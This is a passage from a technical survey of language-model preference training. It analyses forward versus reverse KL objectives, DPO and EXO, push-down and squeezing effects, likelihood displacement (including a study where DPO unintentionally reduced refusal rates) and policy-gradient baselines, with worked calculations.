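Other weights give other targets, which affects comparisons with DPO. Suppose a model trains only on the chosen responses from pairs drawn from the reference policy. A response can't be chosen more often than it appears, and each pair contains two responses, so its share of the chosen responses is at most twice its probability under the reference policy. If good responses start at 2%, perfect supervised training on the chosen responses takes them to 4% at most. Best-of-$N$ can multiply the probability by at most $N$. DPO's target is $\pi^*$, which can be far more concentrated if $\beta$ is small. Supervised training can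 therefore do worse than DPO because its target is weaker, even if the direction of the divergence makes no difference.

### On-policy training without push-down

Lemma 6.1 states that on-policy reinforcement learning and on-policy weighted likelihood both minimise a reverse KL to the optimal policy and are therefore mode-seeking. The derivation above proves this for reinforcement learning. For weighted likelihood, Tajwar and colleagues assert that the loss is the same but do not derive it.

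A different argument leads to a similar conclusion. Suppose a model samples from its current policy, weights the samples by $\exp(r/\beta)$, and trains until it fits them perfectly. By the reasoning of Lemma 6.3, this round minimises a forward KL to the current policy reweighted by $\exp(r/\beta)$. The next round samples from the result and reweights it again. After $n$ rounds,

$$\pi_n(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\exp\big(n\,r(y)/\beta\big),$$

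which is the same as dividing $\beta$ by $n$. If two responses start out equally likely and their rewards differ by $\beta$, the better one is 2.7 times as likely after one round and 148 times as likely after five. Repeated forward-KL training thus concentrates on the highest-reward responses, because the target moves each time the model samples.

On-policy best-of-N and ReST count as mode-seeking under Lemma 6.1, even though both train only on positive responses and never explicitly lower a response's probability. PPO also counts as mode-seeking under the lemma, so this property can't explain why PPO would do better than on-policy best-of-N. Chen and colleagues likewise attribute reinforcement learning's mode-seeking behaviour to its use of on-policy data.

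### What Lemma 6.2 proves about push-down

For offline contrastive methods such as DPO, Tajwar and colleagues don't claim a reverse KL. Lemma 6.2 instead compares two updates from the same model. Both raise the chosen response with a non-negative weight $c_1$, but only one lowers the rejected response, with a weight $c_2>0$. To first order, for step size $\eta$, push-down adds the following amount to the margin:

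$$\eta\,c_2\Big(\|\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_-)\|^2-\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_-)^{\top}\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_+)\Big).$$

The first term is never negative. The second measures how far the two responses move the parameters in the same direction, and if it is large enough, push-down can shrink the margin. The lemma shows only that, for any model and any chosen response, there is at least one rejected response for which push-down doesn't reduce the margin. A given preference dataset may not contain such responses.

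The proof averages over rejected responses drawn from the current policy. The average of $\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_-)$ over those responses is zero, so the second term vanishes and a positive quantity remains. This is a modest reason to expect the model's own samples to work as rejected responses. The result holds on average and assumes that $c_2$ is constant and that rejected responses are drawn independently of the chosen one, whereas real preference pairs are selected by reward.

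The second part of the lemma is that push-down also makes the chosen response more likely than positive-only training would. This requires the two gradients to point in opposing directions on average, or at least not in the same direction. The condition can easily fail because chosen and rejected responses often share much of their wording.

"Mode-seeking" also has a weaker meaning in the lemma, which proves that the margin grows faster, not that probability concentrates on some of the good responses. Tajwar and colleagues argue that the probability taken from rejected responses goes disproportionately to whatever response is already most likely under the model. This would concentrate probability, but it helps only if that response is good.

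### One gradient step in each direction

The most specific claim about speed concerns a simpler setting. Tajwar and colleagues take a finite list of responses, give each its own adjustable logit, and let $q$ be the optimal policy. Lemma 6.4 gives the change in the log-probability of response $i$ after one gradient step, up to a constant that all responses share:

$$\text{forward: }\eta\,(q_i-p_i), \qquad \text{reverse: }\eta\,p_i\Big[\log\frac{q_i}{p_i}+\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)\Big].$$

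The reverse step is the average REINFORCE update, apart from a factor of $\beta$. As *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) explains, the KL penalty can go inside the reward, which becomes $r-\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. This equals $\beta\log(q_i/p_i)$ plus a constant. Subtracting a baseline, its average over the model's own samples, gives $\beta$ times the expression in brackets. The $p_i$ in front is the probability of sampling the response. The same factor weakened the push on rare tokens in the earlier comparison of unlikelihood with $\log p$.

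Theorem 6.5 compares how each step changes the log-ratio of two responses. It covers three cases:

- The model gives two responses the same probability, but the target favours one. The reverse KL separates them faster.
- The target gives two responses the same probability, well above what the model gives either. The reverse KL favours the one that the model already makes more likely.
- The target gives two responses the same probability, well below what the model gives either. The reverse KL pushes the more likely one down harder, relative to the other, than the forward KL does.

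These results hold only under conditions on the constants, which limit the theorem more than its wording suggests. In the first case, the proof requires the current probability of each response to exceed $(q_1-q_2)/(\log q_1-\log q_2)$, a value between the two target probabilities. For targets of 0.49 and 0.02, this threshold is about 0.147. If the model gives each response a probability of 0.01, the forward step separates them about 15 times faster than the reverse step.

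Here is an illustrative calculation, not an experimental result, for a prompt with one bad response and two good ones. The last two rows give the terms from Lemma 6.4 without $\eta$.

| | Bad | Good A | Good B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current probability, $p$ | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Target probability, $q$ | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Forward term | −0.60 | +0.25 | +0.35 |
| Reverse term | −0.63 | +0.37 | +0.26 |

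The forward step favours good B, which is further below its target. The reverse step favours good A, which the model already produces more often. With $\eta=1$, the ratio of A to B falls from 2.0 to 1.8 after a forward step and rises to 2.2 after a reverse step, although the target ratio is 1. Both steps reduce the probability of the bad response by similar amounts, to 0.49 after the forward step and 0.47 after the reverse step. The reverse KL is therefore mode-seeking here, but it removes the bad response only slightly faster than the forward KL.

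In the second illustrative calculation, good responses are rare, with $p=(0.98,0.01,0.01)$ and $q=(0.02,0.49,0.49)$. The forward terms are $(-0.96,+0.48,+0.48)$ and the reverse terms are about $(-0.15,+0.08,+0.08)$. A forward step raises the log-ratio of a good response to the bad one by 1.44, and a reverse step raises it by 0.23, about a sixth as much. The reverse term for a good response is small because its bracket, although large at 7.6, is multiplied by the model's 1% probability of sampling that response.

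The next table shows this calculation for the same target and different starting points, with the total probability of the two good responses always split equally between them.

| Current total probability of good responses | Reverse step relative to forward step |
|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.02 |
| 2% | 0.16 |
| 10% | 0.62 |
| 20% | 1.08 |
| 50% | 2.03 |
| 80% | 2.23 |

The reverse KL becomes faster only once good responses make up about 18% of what the model produces. A larger learning rate would speed up its slow start, but would speed up its later steps too, so the two paths would still have different shapes. (Optimisers such as Adam, which rescale each update, would complicate the comparison.)

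This is hard to reconcile with the claim that mode-seeking helps most when good responses are rare. In simulated tasks, Tajwar and colleagues found that on-policy sampling and push-down helped most when the reward peaked in an unlikely region of the reference policy. Theorem 6.5 doesn't explain that result, because the average reverse-KL step is slower than the forward-KL step in this region.

These calculations unfairly favor the forward step because it assumes exact knowledge of $q$. Real offline training has a finite number of responses. If good responses have a total probability of 2%, a set of eight responses from the reference policy contains no good one 85% of the time, and reweighting those eight cannot add one. An on-policy method faces the same problem with its first eight samples, but it can draw again, and each success makes the next more likely. This advantage comes from repeated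 sampling, so positive-only training on fresh samples has it too.

### The dispute over DPO's direction

Ji, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment*, argue that DPO follows the forward KL. This conflicts with the idea that pushing down the likelihood of rejected responses makes training mode-seeking, which implies that DPO should behave like a reverse-KL method.

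Ji and colleagues extend DPO from two responses to $K$ responses drawn from the reference policy. In the simplest version of their setup, a reward model assigns each response a target share $t_i$, the softmax of $r/\beta$ over the $K$ responses. The policy assigns it a share $m_i$, the softmax of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. The extended DPO loss is $\mathrm{KL}(t\,\|\,m)$ plus a constant. Their alternative, EXO, minimises $\mathrm{KL}(m\,\|\,t)$ instead. They prove that as $K \to \infty$, the gradient of extended DPO becomes that of the forward KL to $\pi^*$, and the gradient of EXO becomes that of the reverse KL. Ordinary DPO is the case $K=2$ with the whole target share on the chosen response. It also multiplies the policy's log-ratio by $\beta$, so the divergence involves a blend of the policy and the reference policy.

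This extended DPO loss still has a push-down term. A training step moves the parameters along

$$\sum_{i=1}^{K}(t_i-m_i)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i),$$

so it lowers any response whose share under the policy exceeds its target share. A loss can therefore contain an explicit negative gradient and still follow the forward KL. As $K$ grows in the simple version, the part involving $m_i$ approaches the average of $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$ over the policy's own responses, which is zero. Push-down then plays the same role as a baseline. It matters when there are only a few responses and disappears from the average update when there are many.

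Conversely, on-policy best-of-N is mode-seeking under Lemma 6.1 even though it has no push-down term. So push-down and mode-seeking are different properties, and evidence for one isn't automatically evidence for the other.

Ji and colleagues agree that the two KL directions have the same optimum if the model can represent $\pi^*$ exactly, but they expect the directions to differ in practice because the model probably can't. A reward model scores a finished response, while a language model assigns probabilities one token at a time, and they cite a proof that token-by-token models can't represent every distribution that models scoring whole responses can define. If a distribution with one peak is fitted to a target with two, minimizing the forward KL spreads it over both peaks and the low-probability region between them, while minimizing the reverse KL concentrates it on one peak.

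They tested this on Reddit summarisation with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. The table gives win rates judged by GPT-4, first against the supervised starting model and then against the dataset's chosen summaries.

| Method | Against starting model | Against chosen summaries |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, preference pairs | 57.0% | 30.5% |
| EXO, preference pairs | 83.0% | 55.0% |
| DPO, reward model | 70.0% | 41.0% |
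| EXO, reward model | 88.5% | 64.0% |
| PPO | 77.0% | 52.0% |

EXO beat DPO by a wide margin without drawing new samples during training, and it also beat PPO, which does draw them. The gap between EXO and DPO is good evidence that the form of the loss matters on fixed data, but not that adding push-down helps, because both losses already have it.

The comparison on preference pairs is also weaker evidence about the KL direction than it looks. With two responses, each loss depends only on $h$, the difference between their implicit rewards, so neither loss can choose between several good responses within a pair. Let $u=\sigma(h)$ be the policy's share for the chosen response. DPO's weight is $1-u$. EXO needs a target share slightly below 1, say $1-\varepsilon$, and its weight is $u(1-u)(h^*-h)$, where $h^*=\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$. If $\varepsilon=0.001$, EXO's weight at the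 start is 1.73, compared with 0.5 for DPO. EXO's weight falls to zero when $h$ reaches 6.9, while DPO's never reaches zero. If the policy strongly favours the rejected response, with $h=-5$, EXO's weight is only 0.08 and DPO's is 0.99. The two losses therefore differ in their effective step size, their stopping point and the pairs they concentrate on. Using the same regularisation settings for both methods, as Ji and colleagues did in these experiments, doesn't remove those differences.

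Their results with more responses are more direct evidence about the direction of the KL divergence. In a task that rewarded positive film reviews, training DPO on four scored responses instead of pairs improved its trade-off between reward and distance from the starting model, but using eight made it worse. EXO's trade-off began to converge as the number of responses rose. With 256 responses to one prompt, they found that DPO gave too much probability to unlikely responses, while EXO closely matched the optimal policy on likely ones. Both findings fit their account, although the second comes from only one prompt.

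Nearly all of this is compatible with Tajwar and colleagues' Lemma 6.2, which describes how fast the margin grows and doesn't state that DPO minimises a reverse KL. Ji and colleagues study where training ends up when the model can't represent the target.

### Does the direction decide how diverse the model is?

A mode-seeking objective should make a model's responses less varied, and reinforcement learning often does this. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) attributes the effect to the reverse KL, which it argues PPO and related algorithms all minimise, making them prone to settle on one solution. Minimising the forward KL would cover more solutions, but it requires samples from the target distribution, which are too hard to obtain.

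GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that the target itself is usually the problem. Under the optimal policy, the relative probability of two responses is

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}\Big).$$

When $\beta$ is small, a small difference in reward becomes a large difference in probability. If two responses start out equally likely and their rewards differ by 0.1, setting $\beta=0.01$ makes the higher-reward response about 22,000 times as likely as the other. If two correct answers have equal rewards, their probability ratio stays what it was under the reference policy, so an answer that starts 100 times less likely than the other ends 100 times less likely, whatever the value of $\beta$. A perfect forward-KL method with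 the same target would reach the same distribution.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that KL regularisation prevents collapse, in the sense that the optimal policy gives every response some probability if the reference policy does. This is much weaker than guaranteeing useful variety, because a response with a probability of one in 22,000 will rarely appear in practice.

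Reversing the KL penalty doesn't solve the problem either. GX-Chen and colleagues point out that the gradient of the resulting objective, $\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, isn't a forward-KL gradient, and that the objective has a different target distribution. The optimum is $\beta\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/(\lambda-r(y))$, where $\lambda$ is above the highest reward and makes the probabilities sum to one. Responses with equal rewards again keep the ratio of their reference probabilities, and as $\beta$ approaches zero the probability concentrates on the highest-reward responses.

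GX-Chen and colleagues address the collapse by changing the rewards. They choose a good response that is likely under the reference policy, then raise the rewards of less likely good responses until the target distribution gives them all the same probability. When a less likely response has the same original reward as the chosen one, its reward increases by $\beta$ times the log of the chosen response's reference probability divided by its own. They report more diversity with no loss of quality, both in language models and in a model that designs molecules, and the change worked with either a forward or a reverse KL penalty. If the reverse KL alone caused the collapse, changing only its target shouldn't have restored diversity.

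Two related papers also focus on the objective. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) explains that, without a penalty, the reward-maximising policy puts all its probability on the single best response, even if the reward perfectly captures human preferences. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise attributes the pressure to collapse to the goal of maximising average reward, and describes the KL penalty as only opposing that pressure. This is consistent with the algebra, because without the penalty there is no full-support $\pi^*$ for the policy to approach by minimising a reverse KL.

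None of this refutes Theorem 6.5, which concerns the path to the optimum. In the example with probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, minimizing the reverse KL first widens the gap between two good responses that the target treats equally, and closes it only later. Tajwar and colleagues note that practitioners usually stop training early, so a model may never reach the later stage. Diversity can also decline during training without any reverse KL to a fixed target. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds that diversity keeps falling during policy-gradient training if there is no KL penalty. Adding the penalty preserves some of the base model's diversity but lowers training accuracy.

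A concentrated model is therefore poor evidence that a mode-seeking loss produced its gains, because a small $\beta$, a reference policy that already favoured one answer, or several rounds of positive-only training on fresh samples could also have concentrated it. An experiment to isolate the effect of the KL's direction would need to give both directions the same target and the same responses, then compare them during training as well as at the end. Ji and colleagues came closest with their scored responses, but they kept those responses fixed, so their experiment can't show whether the reverse KL would keep its advantage if both losses trained on fresh samples.

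## Theory of a single push-down update

Tajwar and colleagues argue that when training lowers the probability of a rejected response, most of the lost probability goes to whatever was already most likely. For a softmax over a short list of responses, simple algebra shows that the most likely alternative always gains probability, but the effect on the other responses depends on how likely the rejected response was initially.

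### Where the probability goes

Suppose each response $i$ has its own logit $a_i$, which training can change freely. A push-down step of size $\eta$ on response $c$ descends $\log p_c$. By the softmax derivatives used earlier for tokens, the logits become

$$a_c \leftarrow a_c-\eta(1-p_c), \qquad a_i \leftarrow a_i+\eta\,p_i \quad (i\neq c).$$

The penalised logit falls by the step size times one minus its probability, and every other logit rises in proportion to its own probability. The new probabilities are

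$$p_c'=\frac{p_c\,e^{-\eta(1-p_c)}}{Z}, \qquad p_i'=\frac{p_i\,e^{\eta p_i}}{Z} \quad (i\neq c),$$

where $Z$ makes them sum to one. $Z$ is also the average of the exponential factors, weighted by the old probabilities, so a response gains only if its factor is above average. The penalised response has the smallest factor and always loses. The likeliest of the others has the largest and always gains.

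The table starts from four responses with probabilities of 0.60, 0.30, 0.09 and 0.01 and takes one step with $\eta=1$.

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.090 | 0.010 |
| After pushing down the fourth | 0.683 | 0.253 | 0.062 | 0.002 |
| After pushing down the third | 0.708 | 0.262 | 0.023 | 0.007 |
| After pushing down the second | 0.809 | 0.110 | 0.073 | 0.007 |
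| After pushing down the first | 0.439 | 0.442 | 0.108 | 0.011 |

Pushing down the fourth response lowers its probability by less than one percentage point, but raises the first response's probability by more than eight. The rest of that gain comes from the second and third responses, which the update did not penalise. Pushing down the first response instead makes all the others more likely.

A small-step approximation gives the general rule. Let $S=\sum_j p_j^2$, which is 0.458 here. Then for any response other than the penalised one,

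$$\Delta\log p_i\approx\eta\,(p_i+p_c-S).$$

A response gains probability if its probability plus the penalised response's probability, $p_c$, is more than $S$. This rule predicts the direction of every change in the table. If $p_c$ is at least $S$, all the other responses gain probability. This is always the case when the penalised response is the model's most likely one.

The model samples response $j$ with probability $p_j$, so on-policy negatives have an average probability of $S$, the level at which pushing one down raises the probability of all the others. In the example, 60% of the model's samples are the first response and only 1% are the fourth.

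A fixed dataset has no such limit. Five consecutive push-down updates on the fourth response, with $\eta=1$, raise the first response's probability to 97% and lower the second's from 30% to under 3%, though DPO's weight would make the later updates smaller as the margin grew.

Sampling from the model changes how often training pushes down an unlikely response, but not what a push does to a given response. The calculation works better for tokens than for whole responses, because any long response has a negligible probability, even one the model has just written. Most tokens in the model's own response were likely given the text before them, whereas a response from another source usually contains more unlikely tokens.

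DPO also raises the chosen response, which changes the result where the two responses share the same preceding text. At such a position, the upward term adds $\eta(1-p_+)$ to the chosen logit and subtracts $\eta p_i$ from every other. Adding the two terms, with DPO's shared weight absorbed into $\eta$, leaves

$$\Delta a_+=\eta, \qquad \Delta a_-=-\eta, \qquad \Delta a_i=0 \text{ for all others}.$$

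The chosen token must then gain probability. But once the two responses diverge, the rejected response's later tokens follow text that the chosen response doesn't contain. With free logits, nothing offsets the push-down on those tokens.

### The squeezing effect in language models

A real network can't set its logits freely, because changing the parameters for one response also changes the model's predictions for others. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, split the effect of one training step into three factors. If the model trains on prompt $x_u$ with response $y_u$, its log-probabilities on another prompt $x_o$ change by approximately

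$$\Delta\log\pi(\cdot\mid x_o)\approx-\eta\;\mathcal{A}(x_o)\;\mathcal{K}(x_o,x_u)\;\mathcal{G}(x_u,y_u).$$

- $\mathcal{G}$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits. For supervised training it is the predicted distribution minus the target, and for push-down its sign is reversed.
- $\mathcal{K}$, the empirical neural tangent kernel, measures how far a change made for one input carries over to another. It acts as the model's own measure of similarity.
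- $\mathcal{A}$ subtracts the average logit change, so that the probabilities still sum to one.

For a single prompt, setting $\mathcal{K}$ to the identity matrix recovers the four-response calculation. For DPO, the expression has one $\mathcal{K}\mathcal{G}$ term for the chosen response and another with the opposite sign for the rejected one. For whole responses, $\mathcal{K}$ depends on the response text as well as the prompt, so the two terms need not cancel. The analysis assumes that the relative influence of training examples on one another stays fairly stable during training. Ren and Sutherland report checks of this assumption on image classifiers and language models.

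The squeezing effect is the flow of probability to the most likely alternative. It is strongest when the model's distribution is already peaked and the penalised response is already unlikely. Both conditions are common in offline DPO, which starts from a confident pretrained model and often uses rejected responses that the model did not generate.

To look for the effect, they trained Pythia and Qwen models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 preference pairs. For 500 of the prompts, they tracked the likelihood of many kinds of text, including the chosen and rejected responses, paraphrases of them, answers to other questions and scrambled words. During offline DPO the margin grew as intended, but the likelihood of every tracked response type eventually fell. Paraphrases of the rejected response fell faster than paraphrases of the chosen one, as the similarity term predicts.

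The missing probability went to the model's top choices. Ren and Sutherland recorded the log-probability of the most likely next token at each position in the chosen response, and the total rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs of DPO. For comparison, the log-likelihood of the chosen response rose from about −130 to −90 during supervised training. The model therefore became much more confident in its first guess at each position, whether or not that guess was good. The top tokens don't necessarily form a sensible response, since each one follows the dataset's text and not the previous top token.

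If the damage comes from pushing down the probability of unlikely text, making that text more likely first should help. Ren and Sutherland tested this by adding the rejected responses to the supervised training stage, then running DPO as usual. The table gives the resulting model's win rate against a model trained only on the chosen responses before the same DPO stage.

| Epochs of DPO | Judged by ChatGPT | Judged by Claude |
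|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.3% | 46.8% |
| 2 | 65.2% | 51.5% |
| 4 | 69.3% | 60.5% |
| 6 | 66.7% | 54.3% |

Training on worse responses made the model slightly worse at first but better after DPO. As predicted, other responses lost probability more slowly, and the model's confidence in its top tokens grew more slowly. These results are some of the better evidence for the squeezing account, because the experiment changed how likely the rejected responses were without changing the DPO loss or the preference pairs.

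This result has other possible explanations, however. The extended stage gave the model additional text to learn from and changed the model that DPO started from. The experiment also had no arm with fresh samples. Ren and Sutherland offer squeezing as a reason on-policy DPO does better, but they left measurements of on-policy training to future work because the training responses change from one round to the next.

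DPO's own gradient weight offers some protection. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning*, argue that in vision-language models this weight shrinks too slowly for moderately easy negatives, where it is still between 0.01 and 0.2. They add another weight that fades as the rejected response becomes unlikely. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, likewise blames "improperly applied gradient ascent" for squeezing, which leaves open the possibility that push-down works when applied properly.

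The effect of one step may not persist through a whole run because, as Wang and colleagues point out, the positive updates change the model on which the next push-down acts. They measured whether each part of the DPO gradient moved the model towards the answers it would give at the end of training. On new prompts of the same kind as the training prompts, the chosen-response term accounted for most of that movement, and the push-down term had no clear effect on it. Squeezing therefore explains a single update well, but it is less certain to explain the final model's behaviour.

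### Likelihood displacement

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) studies likelihood displacement, a fall in the likelihood of the chosen response. The paper calls this benign if the lost probability goes to responses about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

In the simplest experiment, the model sees a statement and replies with one token to say whether it agrees. The model was first trained for one epoch with supervised learning on the preferred tokens, then with DPO on a single prompt with a single pair of one-token answers. The table shows the largest fall in the chosen token's probability during training, averaged over ten prompts.

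| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of chosen | Some of the tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | Yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Other spellings of Yes |

If the logits could be changed independently, the chosen token would have to gain probability, because both answers follow the same text. Earlier work had attributed displacement to long responses, large datasets, limited model capacity or the supervised stage. This experiment used only one prompt and one-token answers, and Razin and colleagues found similar results in models that had skipped the supervised stage.

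Their explanation lies in how a language model computes logits. It turns the preceding text into a vector $h$, the hidden embedding, and scores each token $z$ by the inner product of $h$ with that token's own vector $W_z$. To widen the margin, a training step moves $h$ in the direction $W_+-W_-$. This changes the logit of every token $z$ in proportion to

$$\langle W_z,\;W_+-W_-\rangle.$$

A made-up example with one number per token shows how this can go wrong. Yes is $+1$, No is $-1$ and Never is $-2$, and these values stay fixed. Training the model to prefer No to Never moves $h$ by $(-1)-(-2)=+1$, so the logit of Yes rises by 1, that of No falls by 1 and that of Never falls by 2. If the probabilities of Yes, No and Never start at 0.20, 0.70 and 0.10, they end at about 0.67, 0.32 and 0.02. No is now 19 times as likely as Never, up from 7 times, so the loss has improved. But the model now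 usually outputs Yes, because the step moved $h$ away from the negative direction that No and Never share.

For longer responses, the hidden embeddings matter as well. Let $H_+$ be the sum of the hidden embeddings at each position of the chosen response, and $H_-$ the same for the rejected response. Razin and colleagues derive a similarity score,

$$\text{CHES}=\langle H_+,H_-\rangle-\|H_+\|^2,$$

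and their analysis predicts more displacement when it is higher. The intuition is the same as for the gradient overlap in Tajwar and colleagues' Lemma 6.2: if two responses use the network in similar ways, lowering one drags the other down. To test the score, they ranked the pairs in a public dataset by it and trained separate models on groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. The groups with higher scores lost more chosen-response likelihood, in exactly the predicted order, while the lowest-scoring pairs made the chosen responses likelier. Ranking pairs by edit distance, or by the similarity of their final embeddings, didn't predict displacement.

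They then showed that displacement can undo safety training. Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct each wrote two responses to every prompt in a set of unsafe prompts. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not, and refusals were preferred. If both responses had the same label, a reward model chose the preferred one. The training was meant only to make the models refuse, but after DPO the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama. It fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts.

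For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so training lowered the probability of one refusal while raising that of a similar one. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the drop and raised refusal rates. Adding a supervised term for the chosen response also prevented the drop but raised refusal rates less.

This result complicates the case for on-policy negatives. The rejected responses came from the model itself, so they should have been more probable under it than text from elsewhere, but the model still got worse. Training on a separate set of human-labeled responses from other models caused neither displacement nor a fall in refusals. A model's own responses tend to be more probable, which protects against squeezing, but they also tend to be more similar to each other, which makes displacement more likely. The pairs were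 sampled before DPO and then stayed fixed, so they became less on-policy as training went on, and the experiment can't show whether resampling would have helped. Sampling many responses and pairing the best with the worst might avoid some of the problem if the reward separates them clearly.

### The baseline identity

Online algorithms average over many sampled responses, and the average effect of push-down differs from the effect of pushing down one response. In the four-response example, suppose training pushes down every response that the model samples, good or bad. The second response's logit falls by 0.70 in the 30% of cases where the model samples it and rises by 0.30 in the other 70%. These changes average to zero, as they do for every other logit.

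By the baseline identity from the discussion of REINFORCE, subtracting a constant baseline from every reward leaves the average update unchanged when the data is exactly on-policy. The baseline can differ between prompts, but it must not depend on the sampled response.

The identity is awkward for any account that credits push-down. Suppose each response gets a reward of 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. Without a baseline, REINFORCE raises successes and ignores failures, so it is positive-only training. With the success rate as the baseline, it also pushes failures down, but the average update is the same.

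We can see what does change by reducing the model to a single logit that controls its probability of success, $s$. The derivative of the log-likelihood is $1-s$ for a success and $-s$ for a failure. The table shows how far one sample moves the logit, with $\eta=1$.

| Success rate $s$ | Baseline | Move after a success | Move after a failure | Average move | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
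| 0.1 | none | 0.90 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | none | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.9 | none | 0.10 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.24 |

At a success rate of 0.9, the average update is 0.09 with or without the baseline, but push-down supplies nine-tenths of it with the baseline and none without. In exactly on-policy training, this share is arbitrary, because adding a constant to every reward changes it without changing the average update.

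The noise is real, and a baseline usually reduces it, which is why Ahmadian and colleagues recommend one. But the last two rows show it rising. The baseline with the least variance is

$$b^*=\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[R\,\|\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\|^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\|\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\|^2\big]},$$

which equals the average reward if the size of the gradient is unrelated to the reward. *BASIS* (2026) accordingly describes the value function, meaning the expected reward for the prompt, as the best baseline "under suitable conditions". Here rare outcomes have the larger gradients, so the conditions fail. Lower noise can still make training faster or more stable, and two runs with the same average update can drift apart over many steps, so the identity doesn't guarantee equal results.

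### When the data are off-policy

If the responses come from another distribution $\mu$, the baseline term no longer cancels:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[(R-b)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\big]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\big[R\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta\big]+b\,\nabla_\theta\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\pi_\theta).$$

The last term is the off-policy push or pull described earlier, and it makes the constant part of the objective.

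Changing the rewards for success and failure from 1 and 0 to $+1$ and $-1$ doubles each reward and subtracts 1, so on-policy it only doubles the average step. Off-policy, rewards of 1 and 0 give supervised training on successes, which has a sensible optimum. Rewards of $+1$ and $-1$ add the term $-\sum\mu(y)\log\pi_\theta(y)$ over the failures, which has no upper bound. Le Roux and colleagues warn that maximising this term can drive logits towards minus infinity and eventually make the model degenerate. They add that early stopping, baselines and a KL penalty towards $\mu$ all help by partly or fully ignoring the failures, which also limits what the model can learn from them.

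With free logits, the baseline also controls squeezing. The logit of any response that isn't in the data changes by

$$\Delta a_i=\eta\,p_i\,(b-\bar R),$$

where $\bar R$ is the average reward in the data. A baseline above $\bar R$ raises the unseen responses, the likeliest ones most, as in the squeezing effect. A baseline below $\bar R$ lowers them, and one equal to $\bar R$ leaves their logits alone.

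Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, reach a related conclusion for a broad class of off-policy updates. They ask when the optimal policy is a stationary point, meaning that an update starting there leaves it unchanged. Without a KL penalty, this requires weighting each response by a multiple of $\pi^*(y)/\mu(y)$, except where the reward equals the baseline. With the penalty inside the reward, the optimal policy can be stationary without this weighting. At the optimum, the penalised reward $r-\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ equals $\beta\log Z(x)$ for every response to a prompt, by the same algebra that gives DPO. Subtracting the group average then leaves zero for each response, regardless of where the responses came from.

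Cao and colleagues also show that setting the baseline slightly below the group average adds supervised training towards $\mu$. They prove that this makes the learner conservative about responses that the data cover poorly. Their guarantee then requires the data to cover well only the policy the learner is compared with, whereas without the shift the data must cover every policy the learner could choose. This gives a principled reason to push down less on off-policy data than the average reward would suggest.

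### What breaks the identity in practice

Few real systems are exactly on-policy. PPO and GRPO, a popular relative of PPO that scores each response against others to the same prompt, often take several gradient steps on each batch. After the first step, the batch comes from an older version of the policy. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) describes some mismatch between generation and training as inevitable in practical systems, so the first step may be slightly off-policy too.

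Weighting each response by $\pi_\theta(y)/\mu(y)$ would restore the identity, but the weight is a product of per-token ratios. For a 200-token response, it is about 52 if the current policy makes each token 2% more likely than the old one did, and about 0.02 if it makes each token 2% less likely. Cao and colleagues note that the variance of such weights typically grows exponentially with length, which makes the exact correction impractical for language models.

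PPO's clipping also breaks the identity. PPO stops raising the probability of a response with an above-baseline reward once its probability ratio exceeds an upper limit, and stops lowering the probability of one with a below-baseline reward once the ratio falls below a lower limit. Changing the baseline can move a response from one group to the other and so change whether it contributes to the gradient, which means the baseline terms need not cancel. On the first step of a fresh batch, every ratio is 1, so clipping has no effect.

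GRPO also divides each reward's difference from the group average by the group's standard deviation. With 0/1 rewards and fresh samples, this changes how much each prompt counts but not the direction of its average update. In large groups, it multiplies the update by $1/\sqrt{s(1-s)}$, where $s$ is the prompt's success rate. This factor is 2 at a success rate of 50% and about 10 at 1% or 99%, so very hard and very easy prompts gain influence.

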